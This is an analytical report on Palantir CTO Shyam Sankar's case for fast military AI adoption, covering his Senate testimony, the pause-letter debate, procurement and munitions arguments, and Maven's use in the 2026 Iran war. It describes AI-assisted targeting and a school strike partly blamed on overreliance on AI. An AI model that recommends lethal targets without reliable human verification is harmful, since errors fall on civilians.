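# Shyam Sankar's case for rapid military AI adoption in competition with China

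## 2023: Ukraine, the Senate hearing and the case against a pause

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, argues that the United States must quickly adopt artificial intelligence across its armed forces, or it will fail to deter China and lose its lead in AI to a government with very different values. Sankar made this argument before the Senate in April 2023, a few weeks after thousands of researchers and executives had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

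Palantir sells software that pulls an organisation's scattered data into one place, where staff can search, analyse and act on it. Sankar joined in 2006 as employee number 13, according to his publisher's biography, *Shyam Sankar* (Simon & Schuster), and created the company's "forward deployed" engineering, in which engineers work beside the customer and change the software as they go. His advice to the military draws heavily on that practice. Palantir also has a direct stake in the advice. Government work was its larger American business until the third quarter of 2026, when US commercial sales overtook it, as Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*.

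The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, at first to have software pick out objects in drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied some of the technology, but in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to work on warfare, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System, which helps find and process targets and which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Five years after Google's decision, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Eric Schmitt complained that the company had shunned Maven on ethical grounds while running an AI research centre in Beijing.

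Sankar ties all of this to deterrence, which means convincing an adversary not to attack because the attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Since deterrence depends on what the adversary expects, a capability it does not know about or does not believe in will not prevent a war, though it may help win one.

### The testimony of 19 April 2023

The committee's cybersecurity panel heard three witnesses: Sankar; Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND; and Josh Lospinoso, head of the military technology company Shift5. Sankar submitted a written statement, *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications to Enable Cybersecurity* (2023), then went further in his spoken remarks.

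The written argument begins with Ukraine, which Sankar had visited that February. Sankar wrote that Ukrainian forces had cut the time they needed to adopt new software from "years and months to weeks and days", and that AI-powered software had helped them resist an enemy far stronger by any conventional measure. In the United States, commercial inventions could take years to reach government use.

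Sankar's account of Ukraine is a supplier's eyewitness report. He named no Ukrainian system and gave no purchase dates or measured effects on the fighting. Gizmodo's report on the hearing noted that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had already said the company had offered its services to the Ukrainian military. Ukraine was also buying under invasion, when the danger of waiting is plain and a failed purchase is easier to forgive. The example makes it plausible that a government can field useful software in weeks when it has to, but it is weaker evidence about deterrence because Russia had already attacked.

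In Sankar's account, AI mainly helps a military make faster decisions with more confidence, an advantage the United States needs "to deter its adversaries, and when necessary, to defeat them". He wrote that most operational and strategic decisions in the department still rested on scattered PowerPoint slides, emails and documents. As a better model, he cited Army Vantage, a data platform with tens of thousands of users. He said it had saved the Army billions of dollars by ranking which unspent financial commitments to review first, and had supported commanders during crises in the Middle East and Europe. The most concrete of these results, the savings, concerns bookkeeping. Sankar gave no argument for his claim that faster decisions would make the Chinese government more cautious.

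Sankar blamed much of the delay on Pentagon procurement. The Pentagon's contracting methods had developed around hardware. It often insisted on building software itself, or gave the work to large defence contractors who, Sankar wrote, would never be able to finish it. New software also had to pass a slow security approval, the Authority to Operate, before it could run on a military network. Sankar asked Congress and the Pentagon to speed up that approval, use more flexible contracts designed for software, and buy commercial AI in most cases instead of building it in-house.

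The other witnesses put more weight on data. Matheny recalled that the hard part of Project Maven had been the "elbow grease" of cleaning data and connecting networks, not the algorithms. Lospinoso told the senators that most major weapons systems were not ready for AI, and that the vast majority of the data they generated was never collected. In the written statement, Sankar conceded that many parts of the department needed to overhaul their data systems before they could use more advanced AI, and made investment in such systems (Palantir's own line of business) the first recommendation. But at the hearing Sankar warned against waiting for a perfect data foundation, saying that people on Maven found out their data was "garbage" only because they had algorithms to run on it. Both accounts of Maven can be true, in which case faster purchasing would have removed one obstacle but left the data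 problem unsolved.

Sankar's remedy for this was "field-to-learn", which means giving AI to military users early instead of perfecting it first. In his description, developers build a model into work that a group of users already does, improve it with them in the field, and then extend the refined version to larger groups. Commercial products suit this method because the military can field them without years of development first. Sankar called Maven the department's most successful trailblazing AI programme, "in large part" because it worked this way, and proposed the same approach for a new Army fighting vehicle with partly autonomous driving and improved targeting. For large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, he suggested more routine uses: writing code, searching documents, wargaming, planning and assessing battle damage.

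Sankar's spoken remarks were more urgent. He extended "field-to-learn" to "field to learn to win", which he called "the technological equivalent of throwing ourselves off the deep end" and the only way to learn to swim. He told the senators that no one could then use a leading language model on a secret or top-secret network, and that a tenth of a percent of the department's budget would bring cutting-edge commercial AI to the forces. He said the country also had to spend at least 5 percent on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries".

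Congress allotted the Department of Defense $816.7 billion for fiscal 2023, according to the department's *Biden Signs National Defense Authorization Act Into Law*. A tenth of a percent of that is about $817 million, and 5 percent is about $41 billion. The smaller sum was specifically for closing the gap between the Army's AI and the more advanced AI used by Palantir's corporate customers, such as the insurer AIG. (The Pentagon later adopted commercial models, and by October 2026 Sankar was telling an interviewer that it had already replaced Anthropic's, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.) The larger sum is harder to assess because Sankar did not list the capabilities, estimate what the department already spent on them, or explain why the right share was 5 percent. Gizmodo found it unsurprising that a Palantir executive wanted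 more spending on products like Palantir's. His commercial interest is a reason to ask for the missing figures, but it does not show that the request was wrong.

Sankar's precedent was the early chip industry. By his account, the government benefited from the technology early because it was the first and largest customer. In 2023, by contrast, the best AI came from companies that could prosper without the Pentagon, and Sankar complained that the military had fallen behind ordinary businesses as a customer.

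### The exchange over the pause letter

Senator Mike Rounds then raised the Future of Life Institute's four-week-old letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Rounds thought stopping was riskier if rivals leapt ahead in the meantime, and asked whether anyone could expect those rivals to stop too.

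Sankar asked in reply what would be different in "five months and 29 days", other than "ceding the advantage to the adversary". The signatories had a partial answer. They wanted labs and outside experts to spend the time writing shared, independently audited safety protocols while governments set up regulators and began to track large computing clusters. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published a week before the hearing, proposed seven measures for governments and acknowledged that six months might not be enough for them. The pause was meant to "hold the moving target still" while slower institutions got started.

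The pause never happened, so there is no direct test of what it would have achieved. Regulation did move slowly over the following six months, however. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, wrote in the same piece that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to disclosing its training data. This lends some support to Sankar's doubt about the timetable. It is also consistent with the signatories' complaint that governments could not keep up with the labs.

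On the danger of falling behind, the two sides were partly describing different pauses. Sankar spoke of an American halt that China would exploit, while the signatories had asked for one that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". Matheny objected that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible" to broker, and that it was unclear whether democracies would use the time well. If he was right, the pause available in practice was the one-sided kind that Sankar attacked.

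The Future of Life Institute's fallback argument, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), was that very few developers could train such systems and that six months was too short for others to catch up. The institute's policy paper included an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much computation as the next closest model. On those numbers, a six-month pause would have shortened the American lead without ending it. Sankar would presumably reply that nobody could count on such a margin when, as he told Rounds, surprising breakthroughs were arriving every two days. The letter also called for a pause of "at least" six months, so it could have lasted longer.

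Matheny rejected a pause but took the dangers the letter warned of seriously. In written testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed that companies report large training runs to the government, and that the Pentagon fund controls inside AI chips that would block the training of large models without safeguards. Verifying a pause would require much the same tools. Matheny listed the chip controls among "moon shots", which suggests that verification was still far off in 2023.

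Later in the hearing, Matheny said that what seemed "the strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed to fix their cybersecurity, so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. This is awkward for Sankar because it rests on the same worry about China. A lead is of little use if the rival can copy the models, and rapid progress at a lab with weak security may help the rival too. The argument also answers the question about five months and 29 days, since labs could spend that time improving their security. Sankar did not address it. One could accept the argument and still oppose a pause by requiring stronger security while training continues, as Matheny recommended.

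Sankar thought the "bigger consequence" of a pause might be its effect on the character of AI itself. He said China had declared that generative models must display "socialist characteristics" and must not enable the overthrow of the state. He thought it would be "highly problematic" if such a system became the world's standard, so he called for a "democratic AI". His account of the Chinese text was roughly accurate. Article 4 of the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of 11 April, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), requires generated content to reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and forbids the subversion of state power. But the draft was still open for comment, and Article 2 limits it to services for the public in mainland China. Chinese censorship would reach other countries only if Chinese models won their markets and kept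 the restrictions there. That could happen, but Sankar offered no evidence on how likely it was, or on how a six-month pause would change the odds.

The same draft also complicates the picture of China as an unrestrained rival. Providers would have to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, ensure that generated content was "true and accurate", and retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating a forbidden output. These requirements would be a heavy burden for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, although they would not obviously apply to the Chinese military's own systems.

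Most of what Sankar wanted for the armed forces could have gone ahead during a pause. The institute's staff had written that their proposal did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. The Pentagon could have reformed its contracts, put GPT-4 on secret networks and extended Maven to new users while no lab trained a larger model. The case for quick military adoption is therefore separate from the case against a pause, unless military advantage depends on having the newest model. In 2023 Sankar himself complained that the forces could not use the models that already existed.

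### Regulation, testing and autonomous weapons

Sankar opposed a pause but told the panel that he would welcome a regulatory approach. Fox News reported that senators and witnesses preferred regulation to a halt. In his written statement, Sankar urged the United States to take the lead on an ethical framework for military AI that was compatible with international humanitarian law, and called for continuous testing and a reliable audit trail. He wrote that AI "must augment rather than replace human intelligence".

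Sankar said the models seemed magical inside their "sweet spot" but became "moronic" just outside it. He therefore wanted regulation to focus on finding where a model works and where it does not, through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. He expected model makers to keep testing as they upgraded their models, with different standards for health care and defence. Asked whether AI would soon do everything a pilot does, Sankar replied that current systems were "tools, not agents" and would have to earn their autonomy step by step, as self-driving cars had.

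This is in tension with putting AI into users' hands "at the earliest possible moment". Sankar reconciled the two by arguing that the department learns where a model breaks only by adopting it and attacking it. Lospinoso, who also opposed a pause, wanted more of that work done in advance, and warned against deploying AI broadly and having "to clean the mess up afterwards". The difference matters more for some jobs than others, since a poor document search wastes an analyst's time and can be reported, while a targeting error may kill someone before anybody has learned from it. Starting with a small group of users limits the damage, but Sankar did not say what standard a system should have to meet before its first use in combat.

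The hearing touched only briefly on autonomous weapons. Rounds said that in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) had chosen what to strike without a human order. Lospinoso agreed, adding that other countries would develop such weapons and that the United States would give up its leadership unless it kept investing in the research while developing norms for their use. "I concur with that," Sankar said, and Matheny agreed too. Nobody asked how such weapons fitted with AI that augments human judgement, and Sankar did not say which decisions in war a person must always make.

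## 2024 to early 2026: lost deterrence, weapons production and the role of AI

At the 2023 hearing, Sankar complained that the Pentagon was slow to buy good software. Over the next three years, he developed this complaint into a theory of why the United States might lose a war with China. He also expanded his remedy from adopting AI to rebuilding the industrial base (the companies, factories and workers able to produce the country's weapons and military equipment). He set out the theory in a pamphlet, *The Defense Reformation* (2024), and in *Mobilize* (2026), a book written with Madeline Hart, a strategist at Palantir.

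Sankar's argument shifted in the autumn of 2024. In September, in *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2024), he told the House Armed Services Committee that American industry was large and fast enough, but that the government was unable to use it. He again called for buying commercial software, funding more field-to-learn exercises and giving more of the forces access to the Maven Smart System. Six weeks later he wrote that American industry could not produce even a minimum of ships, submarines, munitions and aircraft. The two claims are compatible if the first concerns commercial firms and start-ups and the second concerns the specialised contractors that build missiles. But while a better purchasing office can buy finished software in weeks, it cannot buy missiles that nobody has the factories to make.

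### The argument of The Defense Reformation

Sankar modelled the pamphlet on Martin Luther's protest against the Catholic Church, gave it 18 theses, and later attached it to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025). He opens the pamphlet by claiming that the West has "empirically lost deterrence". He cites a decade of events, including Russia's annexation of Crimea, the war in Ukraine, the Hamas attack on Israel and more than 300 Iranian attacks on American bases. Sankar then calls China a peer rather than the usual "near-peer", arguing that it now leads the world in mass production as the United States did in the Second World War.

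Sankar blames American slowness on monopsony, a market with a single buyer, in this case the Department of Defense. The department writes detailed requirements and plans its spending years ahead. Companies with other customers leave, and those that stay come to resemble the bureaucracy they sell to. Sankar dates the break to a 1993 Pentagon dinner, the "Last Supper", where officials told the leading contractors that they would not all survive the cuts after the Cold War. By his count, mergers reduced 51 large contractors to five. He thinks the loss of commercial companies, which he calls the "Great Schism", did more harm than the mergers. Chrysler once made both cars and missiles, and General Mills, the cereal company, made artillery.

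The pamphlet's main statistic for this is that defence specialists received 6 percent of defence spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now. According to a note under the chart, the figures cover only major weapon systems, which are part of what the Pentagon buys. The chart also has a middle category for aerospace and defence companies, so the other 94 percent before the Wall fell did not all go to firms like Chrysler and General Mills.

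Most of Sankar's main theses are proposals to restore competition. Since the Pentagon will remain the only buyer, he wants the armed services to compete with one another by running overlapping programmes. He would also move about 5 percent of the budget to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, so that they could shop around. He would end most cost-plus contracts, under which the government repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee, because they give contractors little reason to finish early or cheaply. His favourite contrast is SpaceX, which he says developed a rocket for $400 million that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion. Large contractors would also need commercial customers to prove that they can compete. In a separate thesis, he calls software the "most important and malleable weapon system", and he would have soldiers learn enough coding to direct its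 development.

China complicates this diagnosis because its military is also a dominant buyer. Sankar answers that China never had the schism. By his figures, five large Chinese contractors earned an average of 27 percent of their revenue from defence in 2023, against 73 percent for five American ones. This supports his point about commercial business, but the Chinese contractors are state-owned, so they are poor evidence that free markets would fix the problem.

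Other critics dispute the history. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) rejects the dinner as an explanation for today's shortages. A shorter version instead blames a "Long Supper" of years of privatisation, budget cuts and lost in-house expertise, which left fewer officials to manage more complicated contracts. Foreign Affairs' *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026) adds that governments after the dinner repeatedly deregulated and outsourced, much as technology executives now recommend, and that this helped cause the present problems. The first objection applies less to *Mobilize*, because its history starts between the world wars and puts much of the blame on 1960s planning methods.

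The second objection is harder to answer. Sankar wants both fewer rules and more competition, and assumes that cutting rules will help increase competition. The Stimson Center's *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads* draws on the 1990s to warn that weaker oversight may instead reduce competition and raise prices. Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* applies this concern to AI, where the Pentagon has to establish whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible. Sankar's plan for rival programmes inside the government would offer some protection, because officials could compare products, but it would need more of the skilled officials whose loss the Vanderbilt authors describe.

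### How the plan would deter an attack

At the Hudson Institute's *Mobilize* (2026), a public conversation about the book at a think tank where he is a trustee, Sankar said the military's whole purpose was to make attacking look like "an obvious loser". A simple inequality expresses the idea. An attack pays if

p × G > C

where p is the attacker's chance of success, G is the value of what it would gain, and C is what the war would cost it. Suppose G is 100 and C is 50. At p = 0.6 the expected gain is 60, so the attack pays. At p = 0.4 the expected gain is 40, and it does not. The numbers are invented, and the ones that matter in practice are those the attacker believes.

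AI mainly lowers p, because fewer ships reach the beach if American commanders can find and hit an invasion fleet faster. Greater weapons production lowers p too, because an attacker can no longer hope to win by waiting for American missiles to run out. It also raises C, because the attacker has to expect a longer and more destructive war. Raising C from 50 to 70 would make the attack not worth launching even at p = 0.6.

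Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, so weapons production and AI do not deter equally well. Foreign intelligence services can count shipyards and missile factories, but they will find it much harder to judge how well a targeting program works on a secret network. AI may therefore do little to deter until the United States demonstrates it.

The inequality also leaves out timing. Chinese leaders would have a reason to attack early if they thought their chances were 0.55 today and would fall to 0.4 as American factories expanded. The quick build-up Sankar wants would partly address this by giving them less time to attack before their chances fell, but factories take longer to build than software takes to install.

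### Stockpiles, factories and the budget

*The Defense Reformation* called stockpiles "irrelevant". Sankar argued that the rate of production had been the real weapon, because fighting in Ukraine had consumed ten years of production in ten weeks. He repeated the point to the Senate in January 2025. In March 2026 he told the Hudson audience that the United States had perhaps eight days' worth of weapons for a war with China and needed 800 days' worth, along with the capacity to replace them. He still maintained in the same conversation that the stockpile was not the deterrent.

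Ten years is about 520 weeks, so using ten years of output in ten weeks means using weapons at 52 times the rate of production. Replacing the weapons used in one day of fighting would then take 52 days, and building the 800-day stock he was asking for would take 41,600 days, or about 114 years. This is only an illustration, since it combines a figure from Ukraine with an estimate for a war with China, which would consume different weapons.

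The result also depends heavily on the ratio. In *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, the introduction to an interview with Sankar, Jenkins wrote that Ukraine used more artillery shells in two months than the United States made in a year. That ratio, a little over 6, reduces the 114 years to about 13. Jenkins also used the eight days more narrowly, for how long American antiship missiles would last in a war over Taiwan, while Sankar applied the number to weapons in general at Hudson.

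Whether production is a better deterrent than stockpiles depends on how much of wartime use factories can replace. If a stock covers S days of fighting and factories replace a fraction f of what the forces use, the weapons last S / (1 − f) days. With eight days in stock and f at 1/52, they last barely longer than eight days. If factories replaced half of what was used, they would last 16 days, and at 90 percent, 80 days. Production therefore has to come close to wartime use before it helps much, and getting from 1/52 to one half means a 26-fold increase, which no industry could achieve in the eight days available.

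Sankar notes that the carmaker Pontiac had no stock of anti-aircraft guns and still became the leading maker of one type during the Second World War. But the United States had time to convert its factories. As Jenkins recalls, William Knudsen of General Motors had been organising arms production for nearly a year before Pearl Harbor. A stockpile gives a country that kind of time, which makes Sankar's 2026 position more defensible than his 2024 one. He did not explain why the right number was 800 days.

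Sankar would object to calculating with today's production rates. A Tomahawk cruise missile, a design from the 1980s, costs between $1.4 million and $2 million, and he thinks large orders would push companies to redesign such weapons to be far cheaper to make. He also wants the armed forces to fire more of them in tests, so that factories never run out of orders. These changes could shorten the 114 years considerably, but they would cost a great deal at first. Sankar told the Hudson audience that he had been wrong to say the Pentagon needed no more money and perhaps less, and that President Trump's proposed $1.5 trillion was "roughly right".

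Sankar's reason was that nobody can pick the winners in advance. The United States built 154 types of airframe in the Second World War, and he guesses that ten of them were decisive. This is a fair argument for funding several competing designs, but it doesn't justify any particular total. It also weakens the earlier claim that the Pentagon's main problem was how it spent its money.

### AI as the answer to Chinese manufacturing

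Sankar expects AI to make this rebuilding affordable. China has about a third of the world's manufacturing, and the United States cannot match it by hiring alone. Sankar argued at Hudson that if AI made American workers 50 times more productive than workers anywhere else, goods might become cheaper to make in the United States. He called that figure "a directional ambition", so it is best read as a goal, not a forecast.

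Sankar's best factory example is a parts manufacturer that used AI to cut production planning from weeks to minutes, then had so many more parts to make that it hired a third shift. This is encouraging for jobs, but the extra shift raises output by adding workers, and Sankar gave no figure for output per worker. Faster planning also doesn't speed up the rest of the job. If planning takes a fifth of the time needed to make a part, eliminating it makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. A 50-fold gain would require removing 98 percent of the total time, including time spent on cutting, welding and testing.

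Sankar cited larger gains in his military examples. In Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change*, he said that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq, a figure he credited to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He also said that software had cut the time needed to rewrite intelligence for release to allies from three days to three minutes. Both tasks involve reading, sorting and writing, which language models and image recognition do well. The examples support the claim that AI can speed up a military headquarters, but offer little evidence about how fast a shipyard can weld a hull.

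For manufacturing itself, Sankar cites SpaceX, as well as wartime companies that improved the cost and output of weapons ten- to a hundredfold. These cases show that American industry can make very large gains, but they are weak evidence about AI. The wartime companies had no AI, and Sankar attributes SpaceX's success to other things, such as keeping its engineers close to production.

He also told the Hudson audience that AI was "not on their plan", referring to the long-range plan he believes China has followed since the 1991 Gulf War to undermine American power. This may be true of Chinese strategy in the 1990s, but any surprise has not lasted. In 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed for the country to lead the world by 2030. Sankar himself said the Chinese company DeepSeek had made clever optimisations, although he attributed its model to distillation, the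 training of one AI model on the outputs of another.

Sankar's *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny*, an essay from the end of 2025, gives AI a second role, that of speeding up scientific research. It opens by applying to China a warning that the physicist Edward Teller, known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, gave about the Soviet Union in 1957. Teller said the country could conquer the United States without fighting, by advancing so far in science that its way of doing things prevailed. Missiles would not prevent such a defeat, so Sankar looks to faster research. He praises the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. He calls that aim especially audacious, which suggests that a 50-fold gain is a long way off.

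Teller's prediction did not come true. Sankar argues that this was because the United States mobilised in time, building missiles, spy satellites and the microchip industry. But the Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than many American officials had feared, as photographs from CORONA, the satellite programme that Sankar praises in the essay, helped show in 1961. Sankar acknowledges that the comparison between the Soviet Union and China is imperfect, and argues that China is the more dangerous rival because the Soviet economy was only half the size of America's, while China's is larger after adjusting for prices. This difference is a good reason to take Chinese competition seriously, but it also makes the American victory over the Soviet Union a less reliable guide to what would work now.

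### Taiwan and the claim of lost deterrence

Sankar bases the urgency of his whole programme on the claim that deterrence has already failed. Yet Russia, Iran or groups that Iran supports were responsible for most of the events he lists, and each attacker had its own p, G and C. Russia could invade Ukraine without expecting to fight American troops, since the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. The attacks on American bases are clearer failures of deterrence, but they show that Iran and its allies would risk limited strikes, which is very different from China risking a major war.

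The Chinese actions on the list are the militarisation of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea and operations around Taiwan. Neither is an attack on the United States or an invasion of Taiwan. The absence of an invasion does not prove that deterrence works, since China may be unready or may prefer other methods, but it does make "lost" too strong a word for the case that matters most to Sankar's argument.

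American intelligence agencies offered some direct evidence on 18 March 2026, the day Semafor published *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged in its annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. It added that Chinese officials recognised that an invasion would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. In terms of the inequality, they believe that p is low and that American forces help keep it low, which means that deterrence is working.

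The same assessment gives Sankar some support. It says the Chinese military is making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need, and that leaders will weigh its readiness and the chance of American intervention when they decide, so p could rise. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported the finding alongside a Pentagon view from late 2025 that China was readying its forces so that by 2027 they could win a war over the island. The two are consistent, because a government can prepare for a war it has not decided to start. Sankar kept to this distinction in his Senate testimony, saying that Xi Jinping had told the military to be ready to invade before the end of the decade, but blurred it in his essay by remarking that 2027 was "right around the corner".

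Kowalewski, in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, found none of this surprising, since China has long said that it prefers peaceful unification. The assessment also records that China used patrols and legal claims to tighten its hold on disputed reefs in the South China Sea during the previous year. American deterrence looks weak there, but faster targeting or a larger missile stock seem unlikely to stop coast guard patrols that nobody intends to fire on.

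Sankar's account of Chinese strength is uneven. At Hudson he said Americans would be "better off" thinking of China as a peer, then called the American military the greatest "by a lot" and said the Chinese military was riddled with corruption. He evidently uses the word "peer" partly to alarm people into acting. If Chinese leaders share his low opinion of their forces, they have another reason not to attack.

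### Reviews and the conflict of interest

Reviewers of *Mobilize* mostly accepted its warning. Stewart (2026), in *Democracy's Depleted Arsenal*, found the argument persuasive and the plan sensible. The Washington Free Beacon's *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant* praised the book's historical case studies and lack of partisanship. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer, excerpted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2026), called the book "jaunty, clever and sometimes breathless". Shoebridge (2024), in *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, had already called the 18 theses a "compelling diagnosis" that also applied to Australia, while noting that Sankar "has a dog in the fight".

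That last point underlies the conflict-of-interest objection. Palantir would benefit directly from several changes the theses propose: a preference for commercial products, fewer cost-plus contracts, and easier access to secret networks, which Sankar says the company has waited twenty years for. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) argued that warnings about China help the company sell AI to the Pentagon. It also found that Palantir had hired widely from government and, in one quarter, outspent the much larger contractor Northrop Grumman on lobbying. Palantir did not respond to the project's request for comment.

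The objection grew stronger in June 2025, when the Army Reserve made Sankar a lieutenant colonel in Detachment 201, a new unit of technology executives who advise the Army part-time. According to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com report, the four founding members would not withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Sankar had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before. An Army spokesman said the executives were "not making acquisition decisions" and that the Army had no interest in favouring any company. Palantir said Sankar would give his Army pay, roughly $10,000 a year, to a charity for soldiers.

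Most of the officials and analysts who spoke to Military.com liked the idea of bringing such people into uniform, but nearly all of them criticised how the Army did it. Giving his Army salary to charity does not remove Sankar's conflict of interest, which comes from his position at Palantir. The Army's reply is more relevant but incomplete. Sankar himself says the Pentagon shapes its market long before anyone signs a contract, by deciding which problems matter and what to ask for. An adviser can influence those decisions without choosing a supplier. The Army nevertheless expanded the unit, and The Next Web reported that three more executives joined in June 2026.

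The objection applies more to some of Sankar's claims than to others. Readers have good reason to want independent evidence for his claims that commercial software is the best remedy and that AI will transform factories that may become Palantir's customers. His warning about missile stocks depends less on his word, because Palantir does not make missiles and, according to the Free Beacon's review, the United States runs out of key munitions within weeks or even days in most war games of a conflict with China.

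## 2026: the Iran war, Maven and the dispute over who sets limits

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of the rapid AI adoption that Sankar had argued for before the Senate three years earlier. By then, tens of thousands of people were using the Maven Smart System. In March, Sankar told Bloomberg TV that people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation "made substantially more productive with technology, with AI" (*The First AI-Driven War?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

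### How Maven works in targeting

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the software in detail. Maven shows data from many sources together on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, had 179 sources. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

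Analysts can use language models for other tasks, such as answering plain-English questions, summarising documents and looking for patterns across thousands of detections. Until the dispute described below, Maven used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic.

Most of the time saved comes from the early stages and the handovers between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software removed all the gathering, the same analysis would be finished about 33 times sooner. This is a good argument for Sankar's side, because the work could speed up without leaving less time for judgement. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described a similar gain at a later stage, where one system now does work that once required moving detections by hand between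 eight or nine systems.

Maven does less to speed up confirming that a building still matches its records. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that AI mostly helped the military with unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from a list that Central Command has built over decades and military lawyers review. People check each site again in the last day or two before a strike.

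Maven's accuracy is uncertain. Military Times cited Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS believes Maven has improved dramatically since then but gives no newer accuracy rate.

### The speed of the campaign

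American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS called this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but did not say which earlier campaign it was using for comparison. Sankar claimed a smaller increase in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, saying the forces had carried out "more than twice as much per day of strikes" as in earlier conflicts of this scale.

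Sankar's figures for planning are much larger than the gain in strikes, which also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. In March, according to Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, he said one person had done in two weeks what took 50 people six months in the 2003 Iraq war, a 650-fold saving in labour. On CBS's *Face the Nation* in October, as Stan reported, he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day had once taken 50 people two weeks and now took one person four hours, a saving of about 1,000-fold if the 50 worked 40-hour weeks. The two statements may describe different tasks, and neither came with a source.

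The opening pace of strikes did not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that American forces had hit 13,000 targets by 6 April, which works out at roughly 320 a day after the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Maven had passed the test Sankar set for it in 2023, faster military decisions, but the war continued after the United States had run short of targets.

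### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and its building had once belonged to the base.

Counts of the dead vary, and the later ones are lower. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and in May, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gave more than 170. In October, Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, listed at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations mission also counted 157 dead. Estimates of the number of children killed start at about 120.

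The first explanation was old data. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators also learned that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the military missed the analyst's note, and its systems were not connected to one another.

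A week later, Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, concluded that humans were to blame and that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a list of Iranian businesses included the school. Software that compared old pictures with new ones, or searched the internet, might have caught the error.

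In September, Bloomberg reported that AI had played a larger role in the failure. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the finding, since the officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon had published no conclusion. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

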